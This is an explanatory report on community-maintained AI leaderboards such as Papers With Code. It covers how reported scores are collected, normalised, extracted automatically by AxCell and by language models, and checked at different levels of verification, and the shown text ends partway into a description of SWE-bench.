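# Community-maintained AI leaderboards: how Papers With Code and its successors collect, check and rank reported results

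## What is a community-maintained leaderboard?

In artificial intelligence research, a leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by their scores on a fixed test. A community-maintained leaderboard is filled in by many people, including volunteers, paper authors and the host website's staff, and sometimes by software that copies scores from papers. Contributors mostly collect scores that have already been published, usually by the team that built the system, instead of running the tests themselves. The largest collection of such tables was Papers With Code, a website that opened in 2018 and closed in July 2025. A revival appeared under a similar address in 2026.

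### The parts of a leaderboard

Researchers call the fixed test a benchmark. It consists of a dataset, a task to perform on it, and a scoring rule. CIFAR-10, for instance, is a set of small colour images, 32 pixels on a side, and the task is to say what each one shows. The quantity that the scoring rule produces is called the metric. For CIFAR-10 it is usually accuracy, the percentage of images that a system labels correctly. The rows below come from *Classification datasets results*, a volunteer-built page whose latest entries date from 2016.

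| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Method | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 96.53% | Fractional max-pooling | Preprint, 2015 |
| 95.59% | All-convolutional network | ICLR conference, 2015 |
| 94% | A person sorting the images by hand | Unpublished, 2011 |
| 93.57% | Deep residual network | Preprint, 2015 |
| 90.65% | Maxout network | ICML conference, 2013 |

Each row is an entry: a system, its score and usually a source for that score. The top entry was the state of the art on this list, meaning the best score known at the time, though later systems have since passed it. A baseline is an existing method that a paper compares its own method against. For example, a team that reached 92% in 2014 would have wanted to include the maxout network's 90.65% in its results table to show the improvement. The 94% entry is a human score, useful mainly as a hint of how hard the test is for people.

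A result tuple identifies a single result by its task, dataset, metric and score. For the top row, the tuple is (image classification, CIFAR-10, accuracy, 96.53%). Readers need the metric to interpret the score. For example, the same page ranks systems on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by error rate instead of accuracy, so the lowest score, 0.21%, ranks first there.

The tuple doesn't record who ran the test. A reader needs the score's provenance for that, which is who produced it, when, and from what source. A result is self-reported if it comes from the people who built the system, and independent if someone else ran the evaluation.

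### Why researchers wanted them

A research paper reports its own scores alongside those of the earlier methods its authors chose for comparison. No single paper contains the full ranking, and the results on a popular benchmark are scattered across hundreds of papers. People who work on the problem every day know roughly who is ahead. Singh, Sarkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Automated Early Leaderboard Generation From Comparative Tables* that this knowledge spreads by word of mouth within small circles, which keeps newcomers out.

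Ordinary literature search does not fix this. Singh and colleagues took 26 prominent papers from the leaderboard of the PASCAL VOC challenge, in which a system must label the regions of a photograph by the object they belong to. They then searched Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar for the name of the task, "semantic segmentation". The first 50 results from each search engine contained only seven of the 26. They attributed this to the engines' reliance on citation counts, which are highest for the classic papers that opened a field. A paper that raises the best score by a little may never be cited as often. This was one query on one benchmark, so seven in 26 is not a general rate, but any search engine that ranks largely by citations should favour older work.

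Scattered results also make it easy for a new method to look good against a weak baseline, because readers who don't know the other results in the field can't tell that the baseline is weak. Sebastian Ruder, a researcher in natural language processing (NLP, the branch of AI that deals with human language), gave an example in *Tracking the Progress in Natural Language Processing*. Ten papers submitted to the 2018 ICLR conference tested language models on the same dataset, the Penn Treebank, using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word. The best baseline each paper reported varied widely. This need not have been deliberate, since some authors may not have known of the stronger results.

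### Lists kept by hand

*Who is the best at X ?*, an early community-maintained leaderboard, was a set of tables on one person's web page. It covered standard computer vision tests, and the CIFAR-10 rows above come from it. Its maintainer was frustrated with papers that left out the best-performing methods. Dozens of contributors sent in results through a form, and the page eventually held 50 for MNIST and 49 for CIFAR-10. The maintainer checked every entry once and warned that mistakes might remain. At least one entry looks odd. The last MNIST row has an error rate of 14.53%, almost ten times that of the row above it, and no note explains the gap.

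By 2018 several larger efforts existed, but Ruder found a fault in each. The Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body, had a wiki page of best results, but nobody maintained it and adding to it was awkward. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and Stanford University's AI Index tried to track all of AI, so they covered only a few language tasks. Another catalogue listed language datasets but could not be sorted by task.

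Ruder's alternative was NLP-progress, a collection of plain text files on the code-hosting site GitHub. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the repository to 22 June 2018. According to the project's front page, *Tracking Progress in Natural Language Processing*, a contributor opens the file for the task and adds a row with the model's name, its score, a link to the paper and, if there is one, a link to the code. The contributor keeps the table sorted with the best result on top and submits the edit as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can accept or refuse.

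NLP-progress also set conditions for inclusion. It preferred results from published papers but made exceptions for influential preprints. A dataset qualified only if at least one published paper had used it besides the paper that introduced it. A new table needed at least two results, including the state of the art. If a benchmark already had its own well-maintained leaderboard, as the reading-comprehension test SQuAD did, the project just linked to it.

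This approach worked for one branch of AI, and only as long as volunteers kept entering results. Singh and colleagues named delay as the main weakness of tables maintained by hand, since readers can't use them to find a new paper's result until someone has noticed, verified and added it.

### Papers With Code

Papers With Code began as a small website that matched machine learning papers to their code. Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor, who met at a start-up incubator in 2018, built it as one of their experiments with machine learning tools, without planning a leaderboard. It addressed a basic complaint, which Taylor later described to Nathan Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* as "I'm trying to reproduce this paper, but I can't find the code." The founders saw the site as marketing for a later product until its users persuaded them that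 the site itself was the product.

The next complaint was that the best result on a given benchmark was hard to find. Over Christmas, presumably in 2018, the two founders of Papers With Code spent a month indexing every leaderboard they could find, with the related papers. "I didn't want to do any annotation again after that!" Taylor, one of the founders, told Lambert. They published the tables early the next year. *Papers With Code Adds State-of-the-Art Features* (Tian, 2019) reported more than 500 leaderboards, over 950 tasks and over 8,500 papers with code. The site's own annotators supplied most of the data, and projects with open licences supplied the rest.

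Visitors could edit everything on Papers With Code, and the site kept old versions. Wikipedia works in much the same way. Robert Stojnic, a co-founder of Papers With Code, had been one of Wikipedia's early core developers, according to Entrepreneur First, an incubator that lists the founders' company, Atlas ML, among its start-ups.

Unlike earlier lists, the site linked each paper to the code that implemented it, the datasets it used and the scores it reported, all of which had previously been in separate places. Readers could go from a leading score in the table to the paper behind it, and often to code they could run. They could also start from a paper and see how its result ranked against others.

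The collection grew fast. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) reported more than 120,000 papers, 23,000 of them with code, and more than 2,500 leaderboards, about five times the number Tian counted in February 2019. People still did most of the annotation by hand, with some automation. In a talk at Stanford in October 2019, Stojnic asked whether a program could one day read full papers and maintain the tables automatically. Readers mostly arrived through search engines. Taylor recalled that the site was the top result for "state of the art ImageNet", a search for the best results on a well-known image benchmark, and that it soon had a million users a month.

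Facebook, now Meta, bought the company behind Papers With Code in December 2019. Meta AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020) still described the site as a free, community-driven resource.

*LEGOBench* (2024), a benchmark for software that builds leaderboards automatically, used a later copy of the Papers With Code data, with 11,470 leaderboards, 1,660 tasks and 3,666 datasets. The leaderboards held 70,559 result tuples, or about six each. Their lengths varied widely, but the average suggests that a typical leaderboard was much shorter than the 50-row MNIST list.

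### What contributors hand in

Leaderboards that look alike can work quite differently. The most important difference is what a contributor gives to the operator, the person or group that runs the board. Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024) made the broadest survey of this in *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*. They collected leaderboards from GitHub, the Papers With Code archive and Hugging Face Spaces, a service for hosting small AI applications. They read each board's documentation, wrote to its operators where the documentation was unclear, and found five workflow patterns among 1,045 boards.

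| Pattern, as Zhao and colleagues name it | What happens | Boards | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation integration | The board collects finished scores | 644 | 61.6% |
| Pointwise model evaluation | The operator or a judge runs each model on the benchmark and scores it | 430 | 41.1% |
| Model output evaluation | Contributors send their model's answers, and the operator or a judge scores them | 95 | 9.1% |
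| Pairwise model evaluation | Judges compare two models' answers and pick the better | 27 | 2.6% |
| Direct model evaluation | Judges rate the model itself, without running a test | 4 | 0.4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because 150 boards follow more than one pattern.

Collecting finished scores takes the least work for the operator. A contributor copies a score from a paper or a model card (the description that developers publish with a model), or runs the test themselves and submits the result. The operator may or may not review the submission. On Papers With Code, any registered user could add, change or delete an entry directly. Some leaderboards require more than the score. MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, requires contributors to send the model's answers as well, so that its operators can recalculate the score.

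When a leaderboard scores outputs, the contributor runs the model and uploads its answers, and the operator marks them against the correct ones. GAIA, a test for AI assistants, works this way. This rules out a miscalculated or invented score, but the operator does not see how the answers are produced. Zhao and colleagues note that a contributor could tune the settings or edit the answers before submitting them. They suggest spot checks or rerunning part of the test.

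An operator who runs the models also removes that gap. HELM, a family of leaderboards from Stanford University, works this way. The operator gets a model, or access to one, and runs it on the benchmark with an evaluation harness, which is software that feeds in the questions and computes the score. If the operator is careful, every model is tested under the same conditions. A large benchmark or a long list of models may need more computing power than a small group has.

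Chatbot Arena is the best-known board that ranks by votes. A visitor asks a question, reads the answers of two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. A rating method such as Elo, which chess players use, then turns the votes into a number for each model. That number is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool, whereas an accuracy of 96.53% on CIFAR-10 doesn't depend on which other models are listed. On the LLM Use Case Leaderboard, one of the four boards in the survey that judge models directly, people rank models by personal preference without comparing answers, much as they might "like" a post.

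The 61.6% share of boards that collected finished scores depends largely on one website, Papers With Code, which hosted 566 of the 1,045 boards. All but two of those 566 collected finished scores. Only 80 of the other 479 boards (about 17%) did so, and on 428 of the 479 (about 89%) the operator or a judge ran the models.

The choice of sample biases the count in the other direction. Zhao and colleagues kept only leaderboards with at least one model of a billion parameters or more (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size). That rule removed 6,969 of the 7,539 leaderboards in the Papers With Code archive. Without it, leaderboards that collect finished scores would have had a much larger lead. The survey also covers leaderboards only up to October 2024, nine months before the site that hosted more than half of the sample closed.

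The rest of this report is mainly about leaderboards that collect scores already reported elsewhere, and it uses leaderboards that run the models themselves for comparison. The two kinds differ largely because of cost. An operator who has to run every model can afford only a limited number of benchmarks, while a site that copies reported scores can cover thousands, including obscure ones that no one would pay to run again. But the site's operators depend on measurements they did not make, and on someone having copied them correctly.

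## How does a number in a paper become a leaderboard entry?

Copying a score from a paper into a leaderboard takes judgement, because the number rarely has a complete label in the paper. *AxCell* (Kardas, Czapla and colleagues, 2020) explains its program for extracting results automatically using the example of EfficientNet, a family of image-recognition networks that two Google researchers published in 2019. It writes one EfficientNet result as EfficientNet-B7 (Image Classification, ImageNet, Top 1 Accuracy, 0.844). In the original paper, the 84.4% is one number among many, and the person copying it has to work out the model, task, dataset and metric from the row, the column, the caption and the text.

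### What a curator has to decide

Every leaderboard belongs to a task, so the curator (whoever makes the entry) has to pick one. The choice is easy for ImageNet, which nearly everyone calls image classification. But the EfficientNet paper also reports 94.7% accuracy on Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs to sort by make and model. Kardas and colleagues put that result under image classification too, though a curator could just as reasonably choose a narrower task, such as fine-grained image classification. If two curators choose differently, the results end up in separate tables and neither shows the full ranking.

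Papers also use different names for the same thing. *Efficient Performance Tracking* (Şahinuç, Tran and colleagues, 2024) points out that some papers write "named entity recognition" and others "name tagging" for the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Other papers report results on "GLUE", a bundle of language tests, without naming the individual tasks in it. Mapping these variants to one standard name is called normalisation. It is a big job. *SOTA Evolution Visualizer*, a hobbyist's browser for the archived Papers With Code data, has 2,253 tasks and 3,460 metrics, and many of the metrics are probably duplicates with different spellings.

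A leaderboard entry also depends on which part of the dataset the score comes from. Most datasets are divided into splits for training, for adjusting the system during development, and for the final test. Scores on the development split tend to overstate performance, because the developers used those scores to make their choices. A paper may report both development and test scores. Papers With Code sometimes put the split in the benchmark's name. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "VQA v1 test-dev", a test of answering questions about pictures. Some datasets also come in several languages. CoNLL-2003, a standard test for named entity recognition, has an English part and a German part, and a score on one doesn't belong in a ranking for the other.

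A curator can also record the wrong metric. On ImageNet, EfficientNet-B7 has a top-1 accuracy of 84.4%, the share of images for which its first guess is right, and a top-5 accuracy of 97.1%, the share for which the right answer is among its first five guesses. A curator who put the second number in the top-1 column would overstate the result by almost 13 points. Papers also report accuracy on different scales, some as 84.4 and others as 0.844. If a table mixes the two, the systems with scores written as fractions rank at the bottom.

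The last choice is which of the paper's models to enter. EfficientNet, for example, comes in eight sizes, B0 to B7, each with its own scores. If a paper presents two methods, usually only the better one reaches the leaderboard, according to *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards* (Timmer, Wan and Hou, 2025). It isn't always clear which models count as the paper's own. *METALEAD* (Timmer, Bölücü and Wan, 2026) describes one summarisation paper that had four variants of a network and didn't indicate whether one was the main proposal. Another paper called a method a baseline in the text and "Ours" in the results table. In such cases a curator has to guess, and the guess determines whether the paper's entry is a new method or an old one.

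### Entering a result on Papers With Code

Papers With Code imported some of its first tables from projects with open licences. The code for these imports, *sota extractor*, converted tables from NLP-progress, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and a few other projects into one format. It also copied entries from the official leaderboards of benchmarks, including SQuAD and the street-scene labelling test Cityscapes.

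Registered users could add more results through the website. In its tutorial, Papers With Code encouraged results from journals, conferences and preprints, but also allowed reproducible results from a properly documented GitHub repository. The easy way to add a result was to open the paper's page, click "Edit" and fill in a form. Contributors could also edit the leaderboard directly by adding a row with a model name, a paper and a result, among other things. They could add a column if the table didn't have one for their metric, and they had to save their changes manually.

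Annotators also used a labelling interface for preprints on arXiv, the server where most machine learning papers first appear. They labelled each paper with result tuples and linked each tuple to the table cell that contained the number, which lets someone else check the number without searching the whole paper. Kardas and colleagues obtained 5,406 results from 733 papers this way, or about seven per paper.

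Instead of using the forms, people who ran a benchmark could use the *paperswithcode client*, a small software package from Papers with Code, to create a leaderboard from their own program and keep it synchronized with a live competition. The task had to exist on the site already, but the program could create the dataset.

*Evaluation Table Models*, part of Papers with Code's documentation for that package, lists the fields in which the site stored this information. The table below shows how the main fields might look for EfficientNet-B7.

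| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The task of the whole leaderboard | Image classification |
| Dataset | The dataset of the whole leaderboard | ImageNet |
| Metrics | Each metric's name and value | Top 1 accuracy: 84.4%; top 5 accuracy: 97.1% |
| Methodology | The name of the model | EfficientNet-B7 |
| Paper | The paper with the result | The EfficientNet paper |
| Evaluated on | The date of the result | A date in 2019 |
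| Uses additional data | Whether the model had data that the other entries did not | No |
| External source | The web address of a competition, for example | Empty |
| Is loss (set once for each metric) | Whether a lower value is better | No |

A program adding a row had to send only the model's name and scores. The paper and date were optional, and if the program omitted the field for additional data, the site recorded "no". There was no field for the data split, so contributors had to put it in the dataset's name or the leaderboard's description. There was also no field for how the authors had run the test, which some newer repositories record.

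The "is loss" field sets whether a leaderboard ranks high or low values first. Ott and colleagues found that contributors often got this wrong. They were using the site's data to chart progress in computer vision and language processing, and needed every metric to point the same way. They found 662 metrics with one consistent direction and another 87, or about one in nine, with conflicting directions, where higher values counted as better on some benchmarks and worse on others. They attributed the conflicts to poor data quality and fixed the 87 by hand.

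A leaderboard with the wrong sort direction ranks the worst system first. A reader who knows the field would notice, but a program that collects the "state of the art" from thousands of tables would not. One possible cause is a default in the software package that benchmark owners used to copy tables to the site. Unless they set the direction, the package treated lower scores as better, which is wrong for accuracy and most other common metrics. It is unknown how many of the 87 conflicts came from this default.

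### How AxCell reads a paper

The founders of Papers With Code tried to automate this work with AxCell, a program that takes one paper and returns a list of result tuples. It works in roughly the order a careful person would follow.

The process starts with the paper's LaTeX source, the text file with formatting commands from which most machine learning authors produce their PDFs. Tables in the source have clear rows, columns and cells, whereas earlier software worked from the PDF and had to infer the boundaries between cells. More than 90% of the papers that Kardas and colleagues considered had source files available.

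AxCell then sorts the paper's tables into three types. A leaderboard table has the main results and compares them with other papers. An ablation table compares versions of the paper's own method, often with one part removed to see how much it contributed. AxCell labels all other tables, such as a table of dataset sizes, irrelevant and drops them. It often misclassifies leaderboard and ablation tables because the two can look almost identical, so it extracts results from both and separates them later.

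Next, AxCell labels each cell of text in the remaining tables as a dataset, a metric, one of the paper's own models, a model from another paper, or something else. The name "ULMFiT" alone doesn't show which label fits, so the program searches the paper for sentences containing it. If it finds a sentence in which ULMFiT "significantly improves upon training from scratch", ULMFiT is probably a model. AxCell hides the name before classifying the sentence, so that it learns from the wording around a name instead of memorising famous ones.

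The program now has to connect each number to a leaderboard. It gathers clues from the number's row and column, the caption, the sentences that mention the table, the abstract and finally the whole paper. Then it compares the clues with a list of 3,445 leaderboards that Kardas and colleagues supplied in advance. For each leaderboard *k* it estimates

P(*k* | clues) ∝ P(*k*) × P(clue 1 | *k*) × P(clue 2 | *k*) × …

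The probability that a number belongs to leaderboard *k* is proportional to how likely that leaderboard was before considering the clues, multiplied by how likely each clue would be if the number did belong there. This method, naive Bayes, treats the clues as independent. That assumption keeps the calculation simple, but it isn't quite true, since a paper that mentions ImageNet will usually mention accuracy as well.

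A clue that fits many leaderboards does little to identify the right one. "SST-2" points to the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, while "polarity" can point to the same dataset but may fit others too. AxCell therefore makes the probability of a clue inversely proportional to the number of datasets that share it, so a word that fits three datasets has a third of the weight of a word that fits only one. The formula also allows for noise, because a word may appear near a number without describing it, and this allowance depends on where the clue came from.

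The last step is filtering. AxCell removes results for other papers' models and results with a low probability. For each leaderboard, it keeps only the paper's best score, then applies a second probability threshold. It uses the site's record of whether higher or lower is better for that metric, so an error in that record would make it pick the paper's worst score.

### How well AxCell worked

Researchers grade extraction programs on two things. Precision is the share of the extracted results that are correct, and recall is the share of the results in the paper that the program found. Suppose a paper has ten results, and a program extracts eight tuples, six of them correct. Its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. A program can easily raise one at the expense of the other, for example by extracting only the results it is sure of. The F1 score combines them:

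F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this example F1 is about 67%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either one is low. A "micro" score is calculated from all the results pooled together, so every result counts equally. A "macro" score is the average of separate scores for each group, such as a paper or a leaderboard.

Kardas and colleagues compared AxCell with TDMS-IE, a 2019 program by Yufang Hou and colleagues. Both programs had to extract results from language-processing papers for a list of 77 leaderboards.

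| Micro F1 | TDMS-IE (2019) | AxCell (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Task, dataset and metric correct | 59.2 | 61.9 |
| Score correct as well | 7.5 | 25.8 |

AxCell was barely better than TDMS-IE at recognising which benchmarks a paper had used, but it was much better at finding the right number. It still got the number right less than half as often as it got the benchmark right. Some of the improvement came from cleaner input, because AxCell read source files and TDMS-IE read PDFs. But AxCell was also at a disadvantage because it had not been trained on this list of leaderboards. The answers in the test came from NLP-progress, whose volunteers did not record every result in every paper, so a correct extraction could count as an error.

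The second test used results from the labelling interface of Papers With Code. AxCell's precision was 37.4%, so more than six in ten of its extractions contained an error. Its recall was 23.2%, so it missed more than three quarters of the results. Its F1 was 28.7. These figures cover only the 2,802 of 5,406 results whose leaderboards were on AxCell's list. If the rest had counted as misses, its recall would have been about 12%.

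Kardas and colleagues traced most of the trouble to labelling the cells. Labelling worked best for semantic segmentation, with an F1 of 92.9, where papers mostly use the same few benchmarks and lay out their tables the same way. The F1 was only 77.1 for speech recognition, where AxCell struggled to tell a paper's own models from its competitors'. This mistake is serious for a leaderboard because it can credit a paper with someone else's score.

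Papers With Code used AxCell in production as an assistant to a human editor. The editor selected a cell, and the program suggested the five most likely leaderboards and converted the score to the right format. This division of labour seems sensible, because AxCell was weak at finding the right number but could spare the editor a tedious search through thousands of names. In tests with correct cell labels and hand-made lists of alternative names, its first suggestion was right for 76% of the speech recognition results and 77% of the segmentation results. The right leaderboard was among the top five for 85% and 97%, respectively. Suggestions would have been somewhat worse in real use, because AxCell's own cell labels were not always correct.

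### Language models

A large language model can do most of AxCell's steps from a written instruction. Şahinuç and colleagues built one of the first complete systems of this kind. It splits each PDF into chunks of about 2,000 characters, selects those most related to tasks, datasets and metrics, and passes them to the model with the paper's tables. The model lists the best results of the paper's own methods, then matches the names it found to standard ones in a second round. Ordinary code then converts the scores to percentages where that makes sense and sorts the papers.

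To test the system fairly, Şahinuç and colleagues needed a more complete set of answers than the volunteer-built tables. They built one, called SciLead, by reading 43 language-processing papers themselves and recording the best result for every combination of task, dataset and metric. The table shows F1 scores for AxCell and for GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest of the four language models they tried. The middle column gives GPT-4 Turbo's scores when it had the full list of standard names. The last column gives its scores when the list was incomplete and it had to recognise when a paper used something new.

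| F1 on SciLead | AxCell, full list | GPT-4 Turbo, full list | GPT-4 Turbo, partial list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 63.3 | 90.9 | 70.3 |
| Dataset | 44.2 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Metric | 59.0 | 87.3 | 90.7 |
| Score | 26.2 | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| All four correct together | 19.3 | 55.3 | 40.1 |

The last row matters most for a leaderboard because one wrong field makes the whole entry wrong. GPT-4 Turbo did almost three times as well as AxCell on that row but, like AxCell, was worse at scores than at names.

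The drop from 55.3 to 40.1 comes from name matching alone, because the scores were the same in both cases. When the right name was missing from the list, the model sometimes chose a similar one. For example, it put results for the English part of CoNLL-2003 on the German leaderboard. On the leaderboards missing from the partial list, GPT-4 Turbo did better when it started with no list and built up its own names as it read. A long list of known names is useful, but it also gives the model more wrong names to choose from.

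Şahinuç and colleagues also traced the source of 58 errors in the five papers on which GPT-4 Turbo had done worst. In 19 cases the model had mixed up values from different tables, for instance by missing the best result or swapping the development and test splits. Another 18 came from confusion with the appendix, where authors often put extra experiments. In the other 21 the model had missed the result, often while also getting the task, dataset or metric wrong. These were the hardest papers, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. A hurried person could also make most of the errors in the first two groups, since the model had copied a real number from the wrong place.

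The system did about as well on new papers. Şahinuç and colleagues ran it on 339 papers from a 2024 language-processing conference and 12 medical papers, without giving it any list of names, and checked the 24 fullest leaderboards by hand. It got the datasets and metrics right 92% of the time, but the scores only 48%.

### Why the published accuracy figures are hard to compare

The F1 scores of different extraction programs are hard to compare because researchers have tested them under quite different rules. Timmer and colleagues reviewed ten of these programs in a position paper. One difference they describe is whether the program has a list of benchmark names to choose from. They call a test with a list "closed-domain" and a test without one "open-domain". AxCell needs a list, so someone has to add each new benchmark before the program can recognise it. A real leaderboard site falls between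 the two, because it has thousands of known benchmarks and new ones keep arriving.

The way researchers average their results also makes a large difference. If a program finds all 4 results in one paper and 5 of the 20 in another, averaging the two papers' scores of 100% and 25% gives a recall of 62.5%. Pooling the results first gives 9 out of 24, or 37.5%. When Timmer and colleagues repeated one of the experiments by Şahinuç and colleagues, the same program's recall was 47.5% when averaged over papers and 34.9% when all the results were pooled. The gap suggests that the program did worse on papers with many results, which take a human curator longest.

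Both figures are valid. The first better reflects how well the program will handle a typical paper, which is what an author cares about. The second is more useful to someone running a leaderboard site, because it gives the share of all results that would reach the tables. Timmer and colleagues recommend reporting both and stating the rule. They also point out that most tests use dozens or hundreds of papers, while Papers With Code had tens of thousands, and that most of the research stops before the results reach a working database.

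### What a table of best scores leaves out

All the programs described so far try to find only a paper's best result on each benchmark. For the MetaLead project, Timmer and colleagues recorded every experimental result in the main text of the 43 papers in SciLead, except values that appeared only in graphs. This produced 3,568 results, compared with 295 in SciLead, so the best scores make up only about 8% of the results recorded from these papers.

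| Type of result in MetaLead | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,919 | 54% |
| The paper's proposed method | 809 | 23% |
| Variation of the proposed method | 840 | 24% |

More than half of the results are baselines. Many of these repeat scores from older papers, which may have their own leaderboard entries, so omitting them loses less information than one might expect from their number. Others are new, such as an author's own run of an older method on a dataset nobody had tried it on. A best-score table omits these too, which removes evidence of whether the new method beat a strong baseline or a weak one.

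Results for variations of a method show which part produced the improvement, and sometimes that an apparently important part did very little. A leaderboard with only the best result from each paper leaves these out, along with the failures, so someone planning an experiment can't learn from it that another team has already tried it without success.

MetaLead gives an example from named entity recognition. Two papers have best F1 scores of 91.62 and 90.32 on the same test, and one of their baselines reaches 90.20. A company might prefer the baseline if it were cheaper to run, since it is only 0.12 points behind the second-best score, but the company might never see it on an ordinary leaderboard.

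Keeping every result makes leaderboards long. The median paper in MetaLead has 61 results, against 6 in SciLead, and a leaderboard with ten times as many rows would be hard to read without filters. To make filtering possible, MetaLead labels each result as a baseline, a proposed method or a variation, and records the training dataset separately from the test dataset. Two people who labelled the same papers independently agreed very closely on the type of result. They scored 0.91 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, and 0.94 on a second batch after clarifying the instructions.

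### What newer models can do

MetaLead also tested whether language models could extract all these results automatically. This was a harder test than SciLead's, because a correct record had to include the type of result and both datasets as well as the task, metric and score. The table gives F1 scores for five of the eight models tested.

| F1 on MetaLead | Scores alone | Complete records, list of names supplied | Complete records, no list |
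|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.7 | 48.9 | 25.5 |
| o4-mini | 77.8 | 39.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.2 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.7 | 27.0 | 25.8 |
| Mistral Large | 56.8 | 28.2 | 26.6 |

The scores in the first column come from the test with a list of names. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 99% of the numbers in that test, so reading the tables was no longer much of a problem, but it had trouble attaching each number to the right model, dataset and metric. This looks like a reversal of the earlier results, in which the score was the hardest part, although the task had also become easier in that a program that collects every number does not have to decide which is best.

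Some errors in complete records are also less serious than they look. One model might write "CoNLL-2003 English" and another "CoNLL-2003 English (test)", which a strict comparison treats as different datasets, though a person would accept both. Other errors would matter more to a reader. For example, GPT-4.1 recognised 90% of the baselines but labelled 24% of the proposed methods as variations.

Every model did worse without a list of names, and the best, o4-mini, recovered only a quarter of MetaLead's 283 leaderboards. That figure can't be applied directly to Papers With Code, because MetaLead's leaderboards are much narrower. Each needs its own training dataset and may contain a single paper. The models tested also date from 2024 and 2025, and the best models of late 2026, which are far more capable, would probably do considerably better on the same papers.

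### AI agents at paperswithcode.co

Niels Rogge, who works on open-source software at Hugging Face, launched a revival of Papers With Code at paperswithcode.co in May 2026. From the start, AI agents that use language models have read the papers and filled in the leaderboards, and Rogge checks what they produce.

A week after the launch, Niels Rogge (2026) described in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* how new papers are added. Anyone can submit one through a form, and it can be a blog post or a GitHub repository instead of an arXiv paper. This is important because some AI companies now announce their models without a conventional paper. The software then adds the task, methods, code link and evaluation results. On the old site, contributors had to enter the model's name and scores themselves.

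The site had about 3,000 results at that point. Rogge had started with the models in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used software library, and was gradually adding more. Leaderboards could already show several metrics side by side. The speech recognition leaderboard, for instance, shows word error rate, where lower is better, next to a measure of speed, where higher is better, so each column needs its own ranking direction.

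Rogge gave a fuller account in *Reviving Papers with Code*, a June 2026 post on the forum Hacker News (nielz_r, 2026). The agents parsed papers "at scale", but Rogge still chose which ones, and had so far included only influential papers with results known to be state of the art, such as those on the Qwen 3.5 language model and the RF-DETR object detector. Some entries came from established leaderboards, such as the Open ASR Leaderboard for speech recognition. Rogge wrote that "for now I'm the one verifying results".

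Starting with famous papers probably makes the agents' job easier, because these papers mostly use well-known benchmarks with settled names rather than new datasets. Readers are also more likely to notice a wrong score for a famous model than a mistake from an obscure paper. Neither of Rogge's posts gives an error rate for the agents, so it is hard to say how much work the checking involves. One person can reasonably look over 3,000 results, but the copy of the old site's data in *LEGOBench* had more than 70,000.

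## Who checks an entry, and what does "verified" mean?

Leaderboards use "verified" to mean several things. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of AI programming, got its name because people checked its tasks, but the scores listed there may not have been checked. On some leaderboards the word means that the operator reproduced a score, and on others only that the test ran on a particular company's computers.

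There are roughly six levels of checking. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Level | Errors it catches | Errors it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | None before publication | Any that readers don't notice and fix | Almost nothing |
| Link to the source | Copying errors, if a reader follows the link | Errors in the source | A moment of the contributor's time |
| Comparison with the paper | Copying errors, such as the wrong metric or data split | Errors in the paper | A curator's time for every paper |
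| Rescoring of submitted answers | Miscalculated or invented scores | Answers that the model got unfairly | Storage and a scoring run |
| Rerun of submitted code | Scores that the code can't reproduce | Contamination (test questions in the training data) | Computing time, and the work of getting someone else's code to run |
| Run by the operator | Differences in how contributors test their models | Contamination, flaws in the benchmark and the operator's own mistakes | Computing time or access fees for every model |

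The order is only approximate, because the levels catch different kinds of error. For example, an operator who rescores a model's answers can still put the result in the wrong table, a mistake that a curator checking the entry against the paper would probably notice.

### Open editing and links to sources

Papers With Code let registered users edit its leaderboards without anyone's approval. In the survey by Zhao and colleagues, only two of the site's 566 leaderboards gave any information about who maintained them.

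The site did better on sources. All 566 of its leaderboards in the survey linked their models to a paper, code or a website, whereas 195 of the other 479 (about 41%) lacked such links. A link lets a reader trace a suspicious number quickly, but it doesn't show that anyone has done so, and it doesn't help if the number in the paper is wrong.

### Comparison with the paper

A curator who compares an entry with the paper can catch most copying errors, but the work grows with every paper added. At the revived Papers With Code, Niels Rogge alone was responsible for the checking at first.

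Some leaderboard maintainers rely on peer reviewers to check results. The maintainers of ProteinShake, a set of tests for models that work with protein structures, can't review every submission in detail. Under the rules in ProteinShake's *Leaderboard submission*, they therefore accept only results that a journal or conference has already reviewed, and they strongly prefer a link to code that reproduces the result. This keeps out careless submissions with little work for the maintainers, but peer reviewers rarely rerun a paper's experiments, so a wrong number can still reach the leaderboard.

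The Open Graph Benchmark (OGB) asks contributors for more detail instead. They report their hardware and tuning settings, and state whether the code came from the method's inventors or is a reimplementation. The code's origin is useful to know because a poor reimplementation can make a good method look weak. The operators remove submissions they find invalid.

### Submitted outputs and logs

SWE-bench gives an AI system the code of a real open-source project and a description of a problem in it. The system writes a patch (a change to the code), and the scoring software runs the project's tests. The score is the percentage of problems resolved. The full benchmark has 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects, and the Verified version has 500 of them.

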